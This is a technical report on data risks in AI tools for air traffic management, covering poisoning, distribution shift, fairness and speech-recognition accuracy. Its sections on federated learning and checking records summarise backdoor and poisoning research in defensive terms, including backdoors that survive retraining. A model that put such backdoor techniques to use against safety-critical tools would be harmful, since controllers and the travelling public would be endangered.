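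In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the parameters to a server, which combines them and returns the result for another round of training. One dishonest participant can therefore influence everyone's model, and nobody else sees the records it used. *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026) describes such collaboration between airlines, airports and manufacturers as a trend, while *AviationLMM* (2026) treats it as an opportunity that still needs research.

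Ruiz and colleagues describe the AICHAIN project, which tried the method on two ATM forecasts with data from EUROCONTROL and SWISS International Air Lines. The jointly trained model correctly predicted the routes of flights between Switzerland and London 95.3% of the time, against 95.0% for a model without the airline's data. The project had data from only one airline, so it split the flights between two artificial ones, and it assumed that every participant was honest. The results therefore show that joint training works, but not whether it resists poisoning. The gain of 0.3 percentage points is also small given that joint training adds a new point of attack, though data from more airlines might increase the gain.

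### Evidence from aviation and from other fields

The published poisoning experiments on aviation data concern surveillance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ADS-Bpois*, attacked deep-learning models that detect anomalies in ADS-B traffic without labelled examples. An attacker does not have to falsify labels for these models, only get forged tracks into the archive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *An ADS-B Signal Poisoning Method based on U-Net*, targeted models that classify the radio signals. No poisoning experiment on an operational ATM tool appears to have been published, so outsiders cannot say how many false records would be needed to mislead one.

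Using labelled examples does not remove the risk of tampering. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) trained detectors first on benign messages and then on labelled data that included examples of tampered messages. Their detectors outperformed existing methods, particularly on subtle attacks. But an attacker could hide forged messages in the benign set or change labels in the labelled set, so developers would need to protect both.

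The experiments closest to an attack on an aircraft trajectory predictor involve road vehicles. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) disguises poisoned samples as natural driving, and the resulting model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) attacked jointly trained predictors. One of their attacks, which sends the server harmful updates that look benign, got past the defences they tested more successfully than four other attacks of the same type. These success rates may not carry over to aircraft, which follow filed plans that a provider can compare with radar, whereas cars follow lanes and react within seconds.

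Conflict-resolution tools often use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that backdoor triggers worked almost every time in 12 Atari video games, while the models otherwise played as well as before. Conflict-resolution tools differ from these games because a controller reviews each move and the inputs are mostly positions and speeds instead of screen images. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat high scores in ordinary simulations as proof that a model has not been tampered with.

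Attackers have poisoned AI systems outside aviation. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what outsiders sent them after release. NIST also says that poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A provider can make it harder by retraining only on archived data that staff have checked, not directly on live traffic.

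### Checking the records

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends keeping a log of where data came from and every change since. The log should be cryptographically signed and append-only, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In the delay example, it might show that one account added all twenty records on the same afternoon. It would not help with data that were false from the start. If a receiver picked up a forged broadcast, the log would correctly identify the receiver but would not show that the broadcast was forged.

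To sign a dataset, the provider computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash. The NSA advises that whoever revises the data should sign the new version. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it, but the contents may already have been wrong, and an insider with a valid key can sign false records.

Access control limits who can write to the archive. For rare categories, a sensible rule is to have one person add records and another approve them. This does not stop two people working together or an attacker with both logins, and it does little to protect ADS-B data, because anyone with a transmitter can contribute to it.

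Comparing records with an independent source can catch tampering that those controls miss. An analyst could check the delay records against the airport's own log of landings. Checking all 60 records in the snow category would find all twenty false records, with much less work than checking a random 1% of a large archive, which would have only an 18% chance of finding any of them. The method fails if both sources draw on the same feed, and over oceans there may be no second source.

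Outlier checks, which flag unusual values, are also weakest in rare categories. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Among all 1,020 records, a false 60-minute delay is about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule catches it. In the category of 60, the false records have raised both the mean and the spread, so the same delay is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the rule misses it. A lower threshold would catch it but would also delete genuine storm delays, leaving an accidental gap in the data.

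An influence check measures how much a prediction changes when the analyst leaves out a record. Removing one false record from the snow category lowers the mean by 0.57 minutes, while removing a genuine flight with almost no delay raises it by 0.45. These changes are too similar in size to identify an attack. Removing all the records from one account at once would lower the mean by nearly 17 minutes, which the analyst would easily notice. The analyst can remove records by account only if the provider has logged which account supplied each one.

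In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) developed a defence for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The defence fits the model to the records with the smallest errors and leaves out the rest. They tested it on health-care, loan and property data and found it highly resilient. But in an archive of flight delays, genuine records from rare conditions may also have large errors, so a developer should check which flights the method leaves out.

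### Retraining and outside models

Once the provider has found suspect records, it can retrain the model without them and compare the two versions on independently checked flights. This requires clean older copies of the archive. Retraining removes only the tampering that somebody has found, and it may not help at all if the attacker changed the software. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues planted a backdoor through a flawed component of a reinforcement-learning system, and the backdoor survived full retraining. Another of their attacks needed no access to the training, validation or test data. They tested both attacks on six Atari games, so the results are only indirect evidence about air traffic management. Even so, a provider that retrains after an attack should also reinstall the training software from a trusted copy.

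NSA advises buyers of externally developed models to ask the developer which data it used and to consider requiring a certificate that the data include nothing known to be compromised. The certificate cannot cover poisoning that the developer has missed. Specialists can also search a model for triggers, but NIST warns that most methods for doing this were designed for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. NIST considers protection against poisoning through the supply chain an open problem.

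Participants in a jointly trained model can test one another's contributions. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, simulated six airlines that trained a model to predict how many flights an engine had left before failure. When two airlines had very noisy data, plain averaging of the six models raised the typical error from 9.9 flights to 12.3. Two methods that scored each airline's model on every airline's data and favoured the better models kept the error at 9.5 and 10.1 flights. With only slight noise, the same methods had errors of 11.7 and 12.9 flights, compared with 10.2 for plain averaging. They also become unreliable once more than half the airlines have noisy data.

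The noise imitated faulty sensors, but an attacker would be harder to catch. A model with a backdoor could score well on the other airlines' data, because those data would lack the trigger. False labels can also affect participants other than the one that introduced them. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that they caused errors several links away in the network. Scoring also requires sending each airline's model to its competitors, who may be able to infer something about its data. Airlines that chose joint training to keep their data private may not agree to this.

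## Checking whether traffic data represent the conditions of use

Records that no one has tampered with can still misrepresent the traffic that a tool will handle. A provider might have three years of accurate, signed records that include only nine days of heavy snow. A model trained on them would probably forecast traffic badly on such days, but this would barely raise its average error. To find gaps like this, the provider has to compare the records with the conditions in which staff will use the tool.

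### Gaps in traffic records

Dangerous events are rare, so most records of airport movements show aircraft taxiing normally or standing still. *DESCENT* (2026) presents a model that predicts where aircraft and vehicles at an airport will be 50 seconds later. The developers trained it on aircraft and vehicles picked at random. At Washington's Reagan National, its average error was 28 metres for random picks but 54 metres for the most safety-critical aircraft or vehicle in each scene, typically one moving near a point of possible conflict. A buyer who saw only the first figure would expect about half the actual error in the most safety-critical cases.

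Receiver coverage also limits what a model can learn. Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Phased Flight Trajectory Prediction with Deep Learning*, used ADS-B receivers at a campus in Daytona Beach, which could cover at most Florida and parts of neighbouring states. They removed training flights because student pilots are hard to predict. Almost all flight plans were missing for general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), so Zhang and Chen entered zeros instead. These choices suit an experiment on airliners, but controllers in Florida must handle student pilots too. The model might also treat an airliner whose flight plan failed to arrive as a private aircraft.

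Record quality varies between airports even within one national system. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2024), in *Amelia*, collected surface movements at ten US airports from an FAA data service. Their software interpolated, or estimated from neighbouring points, 0.13% of positions at New Orleans and 9.9% at Reagan National. Interpolation tends to produce smooth paths, so it could hide a sudden stop. About 83% of the aircraft and vehicles had the type "unknown".

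Some causes of delay are missing from traffic data. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines weather data with records of 54.7 million flights, mostly from US government statistics for 2016 to 2024. The 20 busiest airports account for 41.7% of the flights. The data omit ground stops and flow restrictions, so a model trained on them might attribute a delay to the wind when a traffic manager had stopped departures. The number of flights also rises from 5.6 million in 2017 to 7.0 million in 2018. Traffic growth alone is unlikely to explain that increase, so an analyst should check whether more airlines had started to report.

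### Past decisions as correct answers

*Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) notes that developers increasingly train models on what controllers did in the past. But a conflict can have several good solutions, as the data in *Multi-label Classification of Aircraft Heading Changes Using Neural Network to Resolve Conflicts* (2021) reflect, and a real archive contains only the one the controller chose. If the controller turned an aircraft right, a test against the archive would count a left turn as an error, even if it would have been just as safe.

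Past decisions may also have been poor. When more flights are due at an airport than it can land, the FAA can run a ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports. Liu and Hansen (2024), in *Excess Delay from GDP*, studied 1,210 of these programs at 33 US airports in 2019. They used a queue model to estimate when each flight would have landed without the program, and found that restricted flights arrived an average of 35.4 minutes later than estimated.

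Liu and Hansen say the choice of such measures relies heavily on experience and intuition. A model trained to copy the 2019 programs would probably reproduce much of the excess delay. But not all of that delay was a mistake, because managers had to act on uncertain forecasts and the programs moved some waiting from the air to the ground, where it is safer and cheaper.

The same caution applies to using staff approval as a measure of quality. Delta Air Lines said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations from SMART, the FAA's flow tool, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). The FAA's first results included no such figure. The acceptance rate shows that local managers usually found the advice acceptable, but they could not see what would have happened had they refused it.

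### Measured losses at new airports

Navarro and colleagues ran the most thorough test of unseen airports. Their model received ten seconds of movement and predicted positions 50 seconds ahead. They first trained a separate model for each of the ten airports, then trained shared models on fewer and fewer airports and tested each one on all ten. The table gives the average error in metres at the end of the 50 seconds. The seven-airport and four-airport models had no training data from Los Angeles, New Orleans or JFK.

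| Training data | All ten airports | Los Angeles | New Orleans | New York JFK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each airport's own data | 54 | 88 | 26 | 41 |
| All ten airports | 57 | 72 | 33 | 41 |
| Seven airports | 58 | 86 | 55 | 43 |
| Four airports | 58 | 85 | 47 | 44 |
| Chicago Midway only | 108 | 165 | 80 | 74 |

The model trained only on Midway did about twice as badly as the local models. Training on more airports closed most of the gap on average. The seven-airport model was about as good as the local models at Los Angeles and JFK, but its error at New Orleans was more than double the local model's. A provider in New Orleans could not have detected this from the average of 58 metres.

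These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The model predicts four possible paths, and the error is measured only on the one closest to the path actually flown, which a user could not identify in advance. The test days also came from the same month as the training days at each airport. The models trained on fewer airports also had fewer examples, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the variety of airports from that of the amount of data.

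*DESCENT* compared local models with one trained jointly on all ten airports. The joint model had a lower error at JFK (41 metres against 46) but a higher error at Anchorage (53 metres against 44). A provider with an unusual airport may therefore do better with its own model if it has enough data.

Moving a model between continents also changes which data are available. *Queue up for takeoff* (Aghanya, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which of five delay bands a flight will fall into. The model was right 92.7% of the time on US data and 82.6% on EUROCONTROL data. The European data had no field for weather delay and yielded about 15,000 usable flight sequences, compared with 280,000 from the US data. The ten-percentage-point drop therefore reflects differences in traffic, data fields and sample size.

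There is less evidence for en-route sectors. *Multi-Agent Based Transfer Learning for Data-Driven Air Traffic Applications* (2024) states that most data-driven models must be rebuilt from scratch for a different sector or airport. It proposes training a general model and then adapting it with a smaller amount of local data.

### Measured losses in later periods

A model can lose accuracy within days. Xu and colleagues split 287,845 flights from the first half of June 2024 into training and test sets twice, once at random and once in time order. In the second split, the models were trained on the earlier days and tested on the last few.

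They scored seven models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.639 with the random split and 0.582 with the time-ordered one, so about 40% of the apparent advantage over guessing disappeared. This is probably because flights on the same day share weather and congestion, and a random split puts some of each day's flights in the training data. About three test days are too few to show how much accuracy a model would lose over a season.

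Accuracy, the share of flights classified correctly, fell only from 75.1% to 73.3%. When most flights are punctual, a model can score well on this measure by rarely predicting a delay. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) warns against relying on accuracy alone when conditions change.

The pandemic produced a much larger change. In the data of Xu and colleagues, the average departure delay fell from 10.8 minutes in 2019 to 2.0 in 2020. They trained three models on flights from March to August 2020 and again on July and August only, then tested both versions on September and October. All three had a higher AUC when trained on the shorter period, by 0.010 to 0.023. It is unclear from this experiment whether the four extra months of data hurt performance because they were abnormal or simply because they were older. An airspace closure or a new arrival procedure could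 make older records misleading in the same way.

### Testing each condition separately

The provider should first write down the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it intends the tool to work. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* reported that the FAA planned to use SMART at first only for traffic above 24,000 feet. An altitude limit is a good start, but a full statement would also cover the region, the weather, how far ahead the tool forecasts and which data feeds must be working. The FAA added Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October, before the national expansion. Each extension added new airports and weather patterns, so the tests needed extending too.

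The next step is to divide the domain into conditions that might affect the error. For the arrival-demand predictor in the earlier example, these could be fog, thunderstorms, runway closures and holiday traffic. For a speech recogniser, they would include the speakers' accents. Combinations of conditions also matter, but their number grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three runway layouts and three levels of traffic make 36 groups. A sensible compromise is to keep only the combinations that controllers and traffic managers consider difficult.

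The analyst then counts the independent events in each condition and measures the error for each condition separately. Three hundred flights delayed by the same thunderstorm are closer to one independent event than to 300, because a single wrong weather forecast could make the predictions for all of them wrong.

Overall error is the sum of each condition's share of cases multiplied by its error:

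E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here p is the share and e is the error. Suppose a tool's forecasts are seriously wrong 2% of the time in ordinary weather and 20% of the time in storms.

| Share of storm cases | Ordinary weather | Storms | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% | 0.05 × 20% = 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.70 × 2% = 1.4% | 0.30 × 20% = 6.0% | 7.4% |

A supplier could truthfully report an error of 2.9% from a dry airport, while a customer with frequent storms would find an error of 7.4% with the same model. Buyers should therefore ask for the error in each condition and weight it by how often they face that condition. This calculation still assumes that a storm causes the same error everywhere. The New Orleans results indicate that a new location can add errors of its own, so a local test is still necessary.

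### How many storms are enough

A tool can appear safe by luck in a condition with few test cases. If it fails in a share p of storms, the probability that it passes n independent storms is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a tool has no failures in 300 independent storm cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by n, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 storms without a failure.

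Suppose a provider tests the arrival-demand predictor on one year of held-back records, counts each day as one case, and finds no serious errors.

| Condition | Test days | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 292 | 1.0% |
| Fog | 40 | 7.2% |
| Thunderstorms | 30 | 9.5% |
| Heavy snow, one runway closed | 3 | 63% |
| New arrival procedure, not yet in use | 0 | No limit |

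At 30 thunderstorm days a year, 300 cases would take ten years to collect. The provider can pool storms from several airports if the error proves similar at each. It can also restrict use of the tool, for instance by telling traffic managers to use the older counting program on snow days until more data exist.

After changing the data or the model, the provider should test again on a later period and on at least one location that the developers have not used. If the developers test repeatedly on the same storms, those storms gradually become part of the training data, because the developers keep the changes that happen to suit them. Once the tool is in service, a monitor can detect further changes in conditions, but only after they have occurred. The provider should also keep the counts and results, because regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will want to know how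 the developers chose their data.

### Reweighting, synthetic data and simulation

Reweighting makes scarce records count for more during training. If storms are 5% of the archive and 30% of expected use, each storm record gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.05, or 6, and each ordinary record a weight of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The weighted data have the right proportions, but they contain no new storms. In an archive of 1,000 records, the 50 storm records now count as 300, so a mistake in one of them, or a false storm record that an attacker has planted, counts six times.

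Statisticians estimate how much certainty reweighting loses by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. In this example the result is about 430, so the 1,000 weighted records give roughly as much certainty as 430 unweighted ones. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no records.

Synthetic data are artificial records, often produced by a model trained to imitate real ones. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) tests this approach for airports with little data. Its generators were trained on a large set of landing paths from Zürich, then adapted to a small set from Dublin. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step, transferred better than models using another technique, flow matching. Synthetic landings could help a developer add to a small training set. But if the Dublin data cover only ordinary days, the generated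 paths are not evidence of how pilots land there in a severe storm, however realistic they look. The final test should therefore use real flights.

Simulation can produce situations that nobody would create with real aircraft, but the simulator's assumptions limit what those situations include. The simulated conflicts in *Multi-label Classification of Aircraft Heading Changes Using Neural Network to Resolve Conflicts* each involve two aircraft at constant altitudes. Real conflicts may involve a third aircraft or one that is climbing, and a controller may resolve them by changing an aircraft's altitude. High scores on the simulated cases would not measure performance on these conflicts or solutions.

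Another approach is to plan for the possibility that the forecast is wrong. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) warns that distribution shift in forecasts of airport capacity can lead to inefficient or even unsafe ground-holding decisions. Its method considers a range of capacity distributions around the model's forecast and chooses the plan with the best worst-case performance across them. However, a wider range usually makes the plan more cautious, which causes more unnecessary delay when the forecast is right. Someone still has to decide how wide the range should be, and past data may be a poor guide to a change that has never happened.

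### The FAA's digital twins and 20 years of records

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, built from data and used to try out changes. In April 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that vendors had created "true digital twins" of the US airspace, according to FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026). Teams put in more than 20 years of data so that the twins could help improve future schedules and find clashes in them. The announcement did not include any measure of how closely the twins reproduce real traffic.

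Twenty years of data would include more rare events than three years. An airport with three snow days a year would have about 60 of them in the archive instead of nine. But the archive would also include traffic from before the pandemic, during it and during the recovery, along with airlines, aircraft and procedures that may no longer exist.

Whether old records help depends on what has changed since. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* uses "concept drift" only for changes in the relationship between the inputs and the delay. If storms have become more frequent but each one still causes the same delay, the old storm records remain useful, and reweighting can correct their share of the data. If the same storm now causes twice the delay because schedules are tighter, a model trained on the old records will underestimate the delay, and reweighting those records would make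 its predictions worse.

Delay records show signs of change over much less than 20 years. In the data of Xu and colleagues, the average arrival delay rose from 3.5 minutes in 2016 to 7.1 in 2024, and the standard deviation rose from 42 minutes to 58. These figures do not show whether the mix of flights or the causes of delay changed. Some of the rise may come from changes in which airlines reported.

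The FAA could settle much of this by experiment. Developers could train one version of a model on the last three years of data, another on the last ten and a third on all 20, then test all three on the most recent year, separately for each condition. They might find that old records improve forecasts for snow days but worsen those for holiday traffic, and could then keep the old snow days and drop the rest. Comparing overall averages would probably miss this because snow days are so few.

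### Could a flow tool distribute delay unfairly?

SMART affects airlines' schedules as well as the routes of individual flights. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it could suggest moving a flight five or ten minutes earlier, according to Fox News' *AI air traffic system promises fewer flight delays*. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026) reported that Bedford said in October the aim was to give airlines recommendations on their schedules, not to "nationalise" them. Airlines can refuse the suggested reroutes. There is no public evidence that SMART has treated any airline or airport unfairly, but the FAA's published totals do not break down SMART's savings by airline, so outsiders cannot check.

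There is evidence that efficiency and equality can conflict. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) simulated a method for relieving crowded sectors, then added a step to reduce total departure delay. It measured inequality between sectors with the Gini index, which is 0 when all sectors have the same delay and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it. The extra step raised the index from about 0.58 to 0.74, compared with about 0.71 under a simple first-come, first-served rule. These results are for simulated sectors and provide little direct evidence about airlines.

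A tool can also reduce overall delay while increasing it for one airline. Suppose that a tool cuts the average delay of a large airline's 900 flights from 10 minutes to 7 and raises that of a small airline's 100 flights from 10 to 17. The overall average falls from 10 minutes to 8, so the tool would pass a test based on total delay. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) describes planning methods that include fairness across airlines as a separate objective, which makes the trade-off between fairness and total delay visible.

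Air traffic managers already distribute delay by rules. In a ground delay program, an algorithm assigns landing slots in order of scheduled arrival time, which Liu and Hansen credit with improving equity. Flights already airborne, or leaving from outside the program's chosen area, are exempt. Airlines can then swap slots among their own flights, so an airline with 40 flights in the program has far more options for protecting its important ones than an airline with two.

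It is reasonable to infer that a model trained on the final delays would absorb these effects without the rule that justified them. Newark shows how past advantage can enter the data. According to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, the FAA allots flight timings there in proportion to each airline's existing operations, so United gets most of them. A model trained on Newark's traffic would treat that distribution as normal. More data cannot settle whether the distribution is fair, because that is a policy question.

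Unequal accuracy could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues warn that predictions may be worse for passengers at regional airports because their data include few of those airports, but they did not measure the difference. An error at one airport can also affect mainly one airline. Jordan reports in *FAA taps AI to ease air traffic jams for Charlotte's airport* that American Airlines controls roughly 90% of flights at Charlotte. If a tool overestimated demand there and managers needlessly held ten flights at random, about nine would be American's.

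Air Space Intelligence developed Flyways, its product for airlines that is similar to SMART, in close cooperation with Alaska Airlines and later worked with Delta and United, according to WUFT's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). SMART's design may therefore suit the way large airlines plan their flights. This too is an inference, since nothing published shows that those airlines' data or preferences affect SMART's recommendations.

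A provider can test for unfair treatment with the same records it uses to test accuracy. For each past day of bad weather, an analyst would calculate the delay each airline and airport would have had under the tool's plan and under slots assigned in scheduled order. If small airlines consistently do worse under the tool, the provider can look for the cause or set a limit on the difference. The analyst should also count the recommendations each airline receives and accepts, because an airline with few dispatchers may lack the time to respond to a good offer.

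## Measuring speech recognition errors across accents and speakers

A provider that tests a speech recogniser only on its own controllers may not notice that the recogniser transcribes foreign pilots incorrectly. In published tests, error rates differ widely between collections of recordings, but the tests rarely show how much of the difference comes from accent.

### How control rooms use transcribed speech

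A controller who clears an aircraft to a new altitude usually also enters that altitude in the aircraft's label on the radar screen. Transcribing spoken information takes up to a third of controllers' time, according to *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research results service. The article describes HAAWAII, a project that developed speech recognition with the air navigation service providers of Britain and Iceland. CORDIS reports that the software's uses include filling in labels, preparing data-link messages and detecting readback errors.

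Some speech recognition tools are close to daily use. Rohde & Schwarz's *CERTIUM AI* fills in labels, checks readbacks and highlights the callsign, the name that identifies an aircraft in radio calls. The company developed the product with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and showed it in Lisbon in 2026, according to ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* (2026). The SESAR Joint Undertaking announced that DLR has also licensed speech software to EML, which plans to supply it first to Frankfurt's apron controllers, who direct aircraft around the stands.

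Other users need transcripts only for later reference. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, a contractor that runs towers for the FAA, plans to search them for incident investigations, quality reviews and training, according to AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*. Label filling needs a much lower error rate than these uses, because a controller may have no reason to doubt a wrong altitude on the screen, while an investigator who doubts a transcript can replay the recording.

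### Word error rate on one clearance

Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words (S, D and I) divided by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a controller says "Lufthansa three six two descend flight level one one zero", which is ten words. Flight level 110 is about 11,000 feet.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Consequence |
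|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa three six two **descending** flight level one one zero | 1 substitution | 10% | None |
| Lufthansa three six two descend flight level one **zero** zero | 1 substitution | 10% | Level wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Lufthansa three **five** two descend flight level one one zero | 1 substitution | 10% | Instruction attached to another aircraft |
| Lufthansa **362** descend **FL110** | 2 substitutions, 6 deletions | 80% | None |

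The altitude in the second transcript is off by the full usual vertical separation, yet the transcript has the same error rate as the first, whose error is harmless. The fourth is correct, but a simple scoring program counts "362" and "FL110" as wrong words. A transcript with many invented words can have an error rate above 100%.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) grades readback errors by their consequences instead. It accepts filler words and differences in number format, and rates an altitude error of 1,000 feet as critical. This is a better measure for a safety tool, but it depends on an accurate transcript. If the recogniser writes "one zero zero" when the pilot correctly said "one one zero", the grader will wrongly report a critical error.

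Seven of the ten words in the example identify the aircraft or the level. If each word had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all seven would be right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Real errors tend to cluster in the same transmissions, so the actual rate is usually higher. HAAWAII reported a word error rate below 5% for controllers and a command recognition rate above 85%, so up to about one command in seven could be wrong or missing.

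Callsigns are particularly hard to recognize because speakers often shorten them. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas et al., 2018) compared systems from 22 teams on five hours of recordings. The winning system had a word error rate of 7.6%, but 18% of the callsigns it reported were wrong and it missed 17% of those spoken. Its word error rate was 5.5% for controllers and 10.5% for pilots. Most of the controllers were native French speakers, whose accent was the most common in the training data, while the pilots' accents were more varied.

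Developers can reduce these errors by giving the software a list of nearby aircraft. *Speech recognition technology for air traffic controllers* (2018) describes how the MALORCA project compared each recognised command with those that an arrival-planning tool predicted. If the tool had not predicted a command, the system treated it as a recognition error. This check would also reject correct but unusual instructions, which controllers are most likely to give in an emergency. If the list of nearby aircraft comes from ADS-B, an attacker can add a false callsign by broadcasting signals for a fake aircraft.

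Readback checks need especially high accuracy because real readback errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 readbacks contain an error and the tool detects nine of them. If it also misrecognizes a callsign or number in 5% of the 990 correct readbacks, it raises about 50 false alarms. More than four in five warnings would be false, and controllers might start to ignore them.

### Results on Southeast Asian and European recordings

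In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025), Wee, Wong and colleagues from Singapore's air force tested how well models tuned on one corpus, or collection of transcribed recordings, work on another. They tuned Whisper, a general speech recogniser from OpenAI, on 37 hours of air traffic control speech with Southeast Asian accents. They compared it with versions that other researchers had tuned on ATCO2, a corpus of noisy radio recordings mainly from European airports. A third corpus, ATCOSIM, contains clear recordings of controllers with German, Swiss and French accents in a simulator.

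| Whisper model | Tuned on | Error on ATCO2 | Error on ATCOSIM | Error on Southeast Asian speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v3 | ATCO2 | 37.6% | 46.3% | 55.3% |
| Small | ATCO2 | 42.5% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Small | Southeast Asian speech | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |
| Small | Not tuned | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |

Each tuned model did best on its own corpus. A provider in Singapore would be unwise to buy the ATCO2 model on the strength of its European results, and the same applies to a European provider considering the Southeast Asian model. But the table does not show that accent caused the differences. The Southeast Asian model had 37 hours of training data, while the ATCO2 models had about two. The Southeast Asian model was also tested on recordings from the same internal archive as its training data, so the two sets probably shared local place names, radio equipment and perhaps speakers.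 Wee and colleagues do not report keeping the training and test speakers separate.

The ATCOSIM column is a further reason for caution. The small model tuned on mainly European speech did slightly worse on European controllers than the one tuned on Southeast Asian speech, though it should have done better if accent were decisive.

### Separating accent from other causes

Some of the error in such tables comes from formatting. In *Whisper-ATC*, van Doorn, Sun and colleagues (2024) put transcripts into a common format before scoring them, for instance by splitting "501" into "5 0 1". This alone cut the error of an untuned Whisper model on ATCO2 from 71.6% to 29.1%. A version they tuned on ATCO2 and supplied with nearby callsigns and waypoints had an error of 14.7% on that corpus. Wee and colleagues measured 37.6% for a related model on ATCO2, so differences in scoring and setup may matter as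 much as differences between speakers.

Recording conditions can also have a large effect on error rates. *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (Bagat, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Whisper model on artificial speech and tested it on real ATCO2 recordings. With clean artificial voices that sounded like native speakers, the error rate was 53.9%. Limiting the training audio to radio frequencies and adding background noise from real transmissions reduced it to 33.8%. The words and voices were the same, so the 20-point improvement came from making the training audio sound like radio.

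In the same experiment, a model tuned only on real recordings had an error of 22.7%. Adding artificial speech with varied non-native accents reduced this to 21.6%, while adding speech converted to a native accent raised it to 25.9%. Variety of accents therefore seems to help, but only by about one percentage point. Bagat and colleagues could not measure the error for each accent because ATCO2 does not record the number of speakers or their native languages.

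### Earlier tests and the effect of more data

Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues had already found large losses in accuracy when models of an older type were tested on a different corpus, in *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain-Shifted ASR?* (2022). They gave each model 11 hours of training data, which removes one of the problems in the Singapore comparison. A model trained on recordings from American airports had an error rate of 25.0% on other American recordings and 64.1% on Czech ones. A model trained on the Czech recordings had an error rate of 21.9% on other Czech recordings and 54.6% on the American ones. Accent, local vocabulary and sound quality changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

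Two years earlier, *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Motlicek and colleagues, 2020) reported a more hopeful result, using six corpora with different accents. A model trained on 39 hours of mostly Central European speech had an error rate of 66.7% on French-accented recordings from Airbus. A model trained on a different 138 hours, including other Airbus recordings, had an error rate of 14.5% on the same French-accented test recordings but 30.2% on recordings from Vienna. Training on all 176 hours lowered the error rates to 14.4% on the Airbus recordings and 6.6% on the Vienna recordings. The researchers concluded that enough data minimises the problems caused by accents.

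That conclusion holds for accents in the training data. All four test sets came from corpora also used in the combined training data, so the benchmark did not test an unfamiliar accent. The headline average of 7.75% also appears to combine the best result on each test set from different models. The best single model averaged about 8.5%.

More data can also make a model worse for a particular provider. In the 2022 experiments, a model tuned on 32 hours of speech from London and Iceland had an error of 6.8% in London. A model tuned on 132 hours of more varied speech had a higher error there, 9.3%, but a lower error on ATCO2, 23.3% compared with 34.6%. A provider that handles mostly local traffic might prefer the first model, but it would need to check how accurately that model transcribes visiting pilots.

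### Results from 2026

Newer models make fewer errors on real radio speech, but no published result comes close to the 1.2% error rate that van Doorn and colleagues achieved on simulator recordings. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a larger Whisper model that other developers had tuned for air traffic control. Its error rate was 14.9% on ATCO2 recordings and 20.0% on Czech ones. The remaining errors often involved long callsigns, place names and dense phraseology. A buyer should ask whether the developers tuned the model on any of the test recordings.

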